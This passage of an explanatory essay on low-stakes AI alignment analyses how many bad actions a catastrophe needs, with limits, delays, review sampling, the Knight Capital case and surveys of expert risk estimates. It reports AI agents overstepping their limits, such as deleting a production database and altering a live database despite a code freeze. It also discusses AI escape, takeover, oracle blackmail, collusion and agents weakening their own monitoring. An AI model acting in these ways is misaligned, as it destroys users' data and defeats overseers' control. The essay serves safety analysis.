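The formal definition overstates how much a waiting period helps. ρ assumes that the AI behaves well after the bad action, so an AI that had ordered a deletion would then cancel it, and even a one-minute delay would bring ρ close to zero. In practice a person usually has to cancel it, so the delay must be longer than people take to notice the deletion. Railway's 48 hours would have been enough for PocketOS, but OpenAI took 55 days to find the Medicare intrusion.

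A limit has to cover all copies of a model together. If 700 agents are each allowed to spend $1,000 a day, a fault they share can cost $700,000 a day. Under a shared limit of one irreversible action an hour, the agents would need about two days to take 50 such actions, instead of the 43 seconds in the earlier example.

Staged release can greatly reduce the damage from a faulty update while adding only a small delay. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had first sent it to 1 percent of them and stopped when those failed, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

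These measures fail if the agent can ignore them. The code freeze during Lemkin's test of Replit did not lower ρ, because the agent could still change the live database.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the regulator, the SEC, explains how this happened.

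Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg was supposed to stop when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter it relied on to do this, without retesting Power Peg. When orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept sending orders.

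Knight lost an average of about $115 a trade. If each trade counts as one action, losing $100 million took roughly 870,000 bad actions. Even such a large value of Z gave little protection, because Knight made about 1,500 trades a second and reached that number in about ten minutes.

Staff had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

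The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the router. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have halted the trading almost at once. If losses had stayed in proportion to the positions, the mistake would then have cost about $140,000.

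US rules already required such a stop by August 2012. Brokers with direct access to the market had to have controls to block orders that exceeded preset credit or capital limits, or that looked mistaken or duplicated. A limit like this works before anyone has diagnosed the fault, but it has to sit at the last point before the market. Knight had checks earlier in its system, but they could not catch orders that the router itself created.

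Someone who lets an AI agent make payments can copy the idea directly by giving it a prepaid card with $500 on it, which caps its total spending. A rule that every payment must be under $500 would not cap the total, because the agent could make many payments. Neither limit would stop the agent from emailing the customer list to a stranger.

Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied with the rule. They had checked that its existing controls worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An earlier error, in October 2011, had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, and the firm had fixed only the system involved. Knight later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

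### Speed and competition

Most of these measures slow an agent down, and people remove them for that reason. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June about half of the tool's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

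Removing approval prompts may substantially increase output. Business customers who adopted auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most requests for approval, submitted about 25 percent more code changes. The keenest users may have adopted it first, so the mode may not explain the whole gain. But a manager who believes the figure will find it hard to keep the prompts while competitors remove theirs.

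Isolating the agent in a sandbox avoids the prompts but takes work to maintain, since Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration. A company that keeps finding new uses for its agent will be tempted to loosen the sandbox's restrictions a little each time.

Governments have so far mostly offered advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies in five countries wrote together, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance also asks them to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. A company that follows this advice may lose business to one that does not. The trading rule avoids this problem because it binds every broker with direct market access, so brokers with working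 limits do not have to compete against brokers that save money by having none.

Cyber defence is a harder case because delay can cause the damage. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers' agent made several requests a second at its peak. PyPI's automatic security removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour. If it had waited two days for approval, many more machines might have run the package. The agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks is hard to follow here, and they acknowledge that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence.

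A deployment can partly meet the condition by letting the agent take reversible actions immediately and making it wait for permission to take irreversible ones. For example, it could disconnect an infected laptop immediately but need permission to wipe it. This works less well in a hospital, where staff can reconnect a server within minutes but a patient may already have missed urgent treatment.

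### When approval becomes a habit

Separate approval raises Z only if the approver would refuse a dangerous request. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid software testers. During a coding session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these requests overall. They refused about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

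The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Adding the human reviewers would have helped little, because they caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a live database. Anthropic also sells the product and published the study to explain its new default setting. Evidence from real use also favors auto mode, though. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

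If the automated check misses a certain kind of command, it may miss it for every customer, whereas one engineer's lapse affects one project. This weakness matters for the low-stakes condition. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People seem to pay more attention to requests that matter. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. A company could therefore ask for approval much less often, perhaps only before irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would need approval for about eight, provided that the software could recognise them.

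Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, along with regular audits of whether the oversight still works. Anthropic's experiment suggests a simple audit in which a company occasionally shows its staff a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and counts how many approve it.

### One gap is enough

A protection may cover every route except the one the agent takes, as Railway's waiting period did. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April 2026. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same programming interface. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as documented. The gap was therefore already known, but Railway closed it only after the PocketOS deletion.

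PocketOS had backups too, but its founder complained that they were stored on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests likewise depended on a barrier to the internet that turned out not to exist.

Suppose a deployment is safe only if 200 settings are all correct, and each has an independent 99.9 percent chance of being correct. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 18 percent. The settings also have to stay correct. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only when it starts, because the agent can keep using a permission it should no longer have.

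A second protection helps much less if it shares the first one's weakness. If the same administrator account controls both a waiting period and an offsite backup, anyone who gains access to that account can defeat both. Companies also have to test their protections, since an untested backup may turn out to be empty when someone needs it.

### Safety research inside the limits

Buhl and colleagues hope that early, very capable systems could do essential alignment research in a setup careful enough to meet the low-stakes condition. Developers would then use the results to make later, more dangerous systems safe. Their example of such a setup is the offline datacentre with its resets.

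These measures suit research better than most work because a paper, unlike a response to a cyberattack, can wait a week before anyone uses it. Buhl and colleagues suppose that a 12-hour run replaces one to two weeks of human labour. With two runs a day, one datacentre would do the work of roughly 15 to 30 full-time researchers, if every run succeeded. If a person spent two days checking each paper, this would occupy about six people full time. That is a lot of labour, but much less than the runs would replace.

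The most valuable results can also do the most harm if they are wrong. If a company relies on one paper to decide how to train its next model, a false paper could do as much harm as the failure of that model. Developers could repeat the paper's main experiment themselves and try the method on a small model first. That would expose many errors, though not a flaw that appears only in larger models.

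The hope therefore seems reasonable for results that people can easily check, such as a bug in a safety test or a faster way to run an experiment. It is much less reasonable for a question like whether a new model is safe to release, which people ask the AI because they cannot easily check the answer themselves.

One reviewer of Christiano's essay, *Low-stakes alignment*, thinks that existing techniques have mostly solved alignment for low-stakes settings. If so, a developer would only need to keep the stakes low. Buhl and colleagues are more cautious, and write that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

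Their design also includes the oracle, the copy that talks to researchers, which needs its own safety argument. That argument would have to cover persuasion, blackmail, misleading advice and the loss of skill among people who over-rely on it. A second argument would have to show that the oracle and the agent do not secretly work together. Buhl and colleagues develop neither argument. A company could leave out the oracle and have its researchers plan the work themselves, which would avoid these risks but lose some of the help that made the system attractive.

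## How much of the risk needs many actions?

A company choosing among these protections needs to know what kind of failure to expect. Spending limits and offline backups help when a few actions could be disastrous, but they help much less when the harm comes from thousands of actions that reviewers approved.

Researchers who study how to oversee AI divide failures in roughly this way. Suppose people carefully check a random 2 percent of an AI's actions during deployment. They may fail to recognise a bad action when they see one, or the harm may be concentrated in so few actions, or so short a time, that the checks miss it or come too late. If a catastrophe takes 20 bad actions, the reviewers have only a 33 percent chance of seeing any of them, but if it takes 200, the chance is 98 percent. Even when there are many bad actions, the checks may come too late if the actions all happen at once.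 If 1,000 copies each take one bad action in the same minute, about 20 of them go to reviewers, who may need two hours to judge them.

Developers can reduce concentrated failures without improving the reviewers' judgement. A cheap automated monitor can read every action and send the most suspicious ones to human reviewers, and developers can suspend their agents when warnings suddenly increase. Neither measure helps against a harmful recommendation that even the best reviewer would approve.

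When the low-stakes condition holds, random checks will reach plenty of the bad actions in time, so the only remaining problem is that reviewers may not recognise them. When it does not hold, a catastrophe can involve both bad actions that were not checked in time and bad actions that were checked but not recognised. Suppose a catastrophe takes ten bad actions, and reviewers check one action in five and recognise one bad action in four. They have a 40 percent chance of catching at least one of the ten. That chance would rise to 89 percent if they recognised every bad action they checked, and to 94 percent if they checked every action. Either improvement would probably have prevented the catastrophe, so nobody can say what share of it each problem caused.

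Whether a failure counts as few-action or many-action can also depend on how quickly the AI moves. An AI running a power plant might seize control of much else, so that nobody can shut the plant down. This takeover is a few-action failure if the AI escapes from the plant's computers in a few actions, but a many-action failure if it extends its reach gradually over many months. In the gradual case, people have a chance to notice the effects while they are still small.

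### Where researchers see the danger

The reviewer of *Low-stakes alignment* who thinks that existing techniques have mostly solved the many-action problem says, in support, that more of the scenarios researchers now discuss rely on a deceptive AI that changes the world abruptly and irreversibly. This is weak evidence, since researchers may also write about abrupt takeovers because they are easier to describe. Opinion had earlier moved the other way. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) asked researchers in AI safety and governance about a scenario in which one hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and 69 percent said they thought it less likely than when they entered the field.

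The reviewer's claim is most convincing where people can see what is wrong, as they could with GPT-4o's flattery, and much less so for research advice that is sound at every step but steers a laboratory away from noticing its own mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland expect AI to transform the world rapidly, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect gradual change like that brought by electricity. But in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and their co-authors agree that alignment is not solved and that current AI systems are misaligned, often in ways that tests do not detect.

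Christiano thought serious loss could come entirely through small steps, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops a similar view in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an overt takeover, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken elections, markets and public trust until a modest shock sets off a collapse. She notes that Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. His definition excludes slow catastrophes regardless of the evidence.

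But whether her scenario needs many actions depends on when the count starts. There may be thousands of harmful actions in the ten years before the collapse and only one in the last day. Z falls as society grows more fragile, which also happens in Christiano's story of influence-seeking systems.

A catastrophe may not need many steps, even when each one is small. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a small hacking group that can attack familiar systems but gets stuck on a target with unfamiliar software. Explaining the software is acceptable help for an AI to give, but it may be all the group lacked. The paper rejects the reply that alignment only has to prevent catastrophes, because nobody can identify in advance all the small changes that might combine into one. That is a good reason not to ignore minor harms, but the hacking example may not involve many small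 changes, since the group might have needed only one answer.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that disruption alone can make people lose control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without any AI gaining control of it. This widens the range of dangers beyond takeover but does not settle how many actions are needed, since a food supply could fail because of one bad software update or after years of growing dependence.

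Shlegeris and Habryka's exchange about datacentres suggests that the dangerous actions will change as AI improves. Early systems might take control through easy steps, while much more capable ones could kill people directly. Both routes may need only a few bad actions, so a developer who blocks the first has not made later systems low-stakes.

A more hopeful position is that people can keep important uses of AI within the condition. Buhl and colleagues argue this for one isolated research agent. The joint essay in Asterisk recommends more broadly that people not give AI systems enough power to cause a catastrophe if they are misaligned. Its co-authors oppose letting current systems control datacentres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions on their own. But this is a recommendation, and AI companies already run agents that can weaken their own monitoring. Kokotajlo,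 Lifland and their colleague expect control methods that do not rely on alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so in their view this protection is temporary.

### What the disagreement turns on

These positions partly reflect different guesses about how capable AI will be when the risk is greatest. A weak system with narrow access can probably cause a catastrophe only through many errors or many copies. A system that can design weapons or hide a plan for months may need far fewer actions. However, access can make up for ability, as it did with the CrowdStrike update, which had no intelligence.

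The speed of progress matters because people need time to correct mistakes. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, which would make today's arguments about what it cannot do irrelevant. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano thought that if progress is fast, the basic problems would stay the same but would occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. A laboratory with thousands of agents could then go through a decade's worth of small steps in a few weeks. The harm would still take many actions, but developers would have little chance to retrain between them.

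Forecasters also expect the risk to depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate for 2100 was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is a reason to worry about the correction latency k whatever the value of Z.

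People also differ on how much institutions slow things down. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. According to its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group ended with a median estimate of 20 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12 percent. Their estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 and 30 percent.

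Much of the gap was therefore about timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and the groups also disagreed about how well society would respond to danger. If the sceptics are right, people will have centuries to notice and correct a decline. But even if the world changes slowly, a single decision in a crisis could do irreversible damage in 2300.

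The sceptics worked for a median of 80 hours and the worried group for 31, but arguing changed neither group's views much. They looked for questions that could be answered by 2030, and one of the best was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities in AI, such as avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups.

### One overdose, counted twice

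People who agree on every fact may still disagree about the number of actions. Suppose an AI agent maintains the software for hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs. Over eight weeks it makes 60 edits, each weakening one check on the dose. The manufacturer installs all 60 in one update, and by the next morning the pumps have given hundreds of patients fatal overdoses.

If each edit is an action, it took 60 bad actions to cause the deaths. No single edit would have killed anyone, because the other checks would have stopped the overdose. A developer that retrained the agent every week had several opportunities to correct it. By this count, the deaths are a many-action failure, and they happened because reviewers did not recognise what was wrong with the edits.

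If each update counts as an action, the agent took one bad action, and hundreds of people died within a day, before retraining could help. By this count, the deployment clearly failed the low-stakes condition.

Both counts describe the same edits, update and deaths. As with Buhl and colleagues' research agent, the useful count is the number of things people actually review. If reviewers assess every edit and have an independent 5 percent chance of catching each bad one, they have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the 60. If they assess only the finished update, they have one chance to catch the problem.

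The notes *Low vs high stakes alignment* describe a similar case but leave its classification open. Harm occurs only once 100 preconditions are in place, and none is harmful by itself. The case could be treated as a many-action problem by counting each precondition as a harm, or as a single high-stakes failure. Counting preconditions as harms gives reviewers something to correct early but, like the stricter test for enabling actions, would penalise much ordinary work.

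### Why no survey gives the share

No survey or forecast seems to give a figure for how much of the risk needs many actions. The closest is a 2020 survey in which Clarke and colleagues asked 75 researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The median was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each scenario and 20 percent for "other".

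None of the survey's five scenarios specifies a number of actions. The table summarizes each scenario, with invented examples of how it might involve few or many bad actions.

| Scenario | With few bad actions | With many |
|---|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | It seizes its own datacentre | It breaks into thousands of companies in a week |
| Influence-seeking AIs fail together | One failure at a bad moment starts the collapse | The AIs spend years gaining influence |
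| AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure | No obvious example | Millions of decisions each neglect what people want |
| AI makes a war worse | One false warning leads to a launch | Years of slanted briefings make both sides hostile |
| People misuse AI | One answer supplies the missing step for a weapon | A group gets help with thousands of small tasks |

Only the scenario about easily measured goals clearly belongs on the many-action side. The mean response for each of the five scenarios was between 15 and 18 percent, so the survey is compatible with a many-action share from about 15 percent to nearly all of the risk. Respondents were also unsure, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and Clarke has acknowledged that the scenarios overlap.

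Newer studies divide the risk by type of hazard. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks. They estimated the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, if organisations and governments took no further measures, at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent for competition between developers. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. Dangerous capabilities include both persuasion, which may take many conversations, and weapons development, which may take few. Help with a biological weapon could also count under more than one heading, so nobody can add the figures and split the total into risks that need few actions and risks that need many.

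The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, and forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. These sound like concentrated failures, but asking about an event tends to make people think of sudden harm. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers avoided this problem by giving one probability for extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the survey's median answer as 5 percent and its mean as 16.2 percent, but a single total cannot show how much of the danger is gradual.

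Formal models don't supply the missing figure either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats catastrophe as an irreversible loss of control that has some chance of happening each month. If that chance is a constant 1 percent, the chance over a year is about 11 percent. The model describes when control ends but doesn't count the bad actions that came before. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that catastrophe is possible in a wide class of cases, but calculating its probability would require an assumption about which flawed goals training tends to produce. In one standard way of making that assumption, a technical choice can make the probability of any particular goal as large or small as one likes.

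Aircraft engineers can aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers cannot calculate whether AI systems meet such a target, because they have no record of past catastrophes to count, the systems keep changing, and nobody has a complete list of the ways they can fail. To estimate the share of risk that needs many actions, researchers would have to overcome these problems both for failures that take many actions and for those that take few. They would also have to agree on what counts as one action.

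The many-action share would also change whenever developers reduced only one of the two risks. Suppose the chance of a few-action catastrophe is 3 percent and the chance of a many-action one is 1 percent, with no overlap. A quarter of the risk then needs many actions. If better backups and permissions cut the 3 percent to 0.5 percent, that share rises to two thirds, even though the many-action risk is still 1 percent and the total risk has fallen from 4 percent to 1.5 percent.
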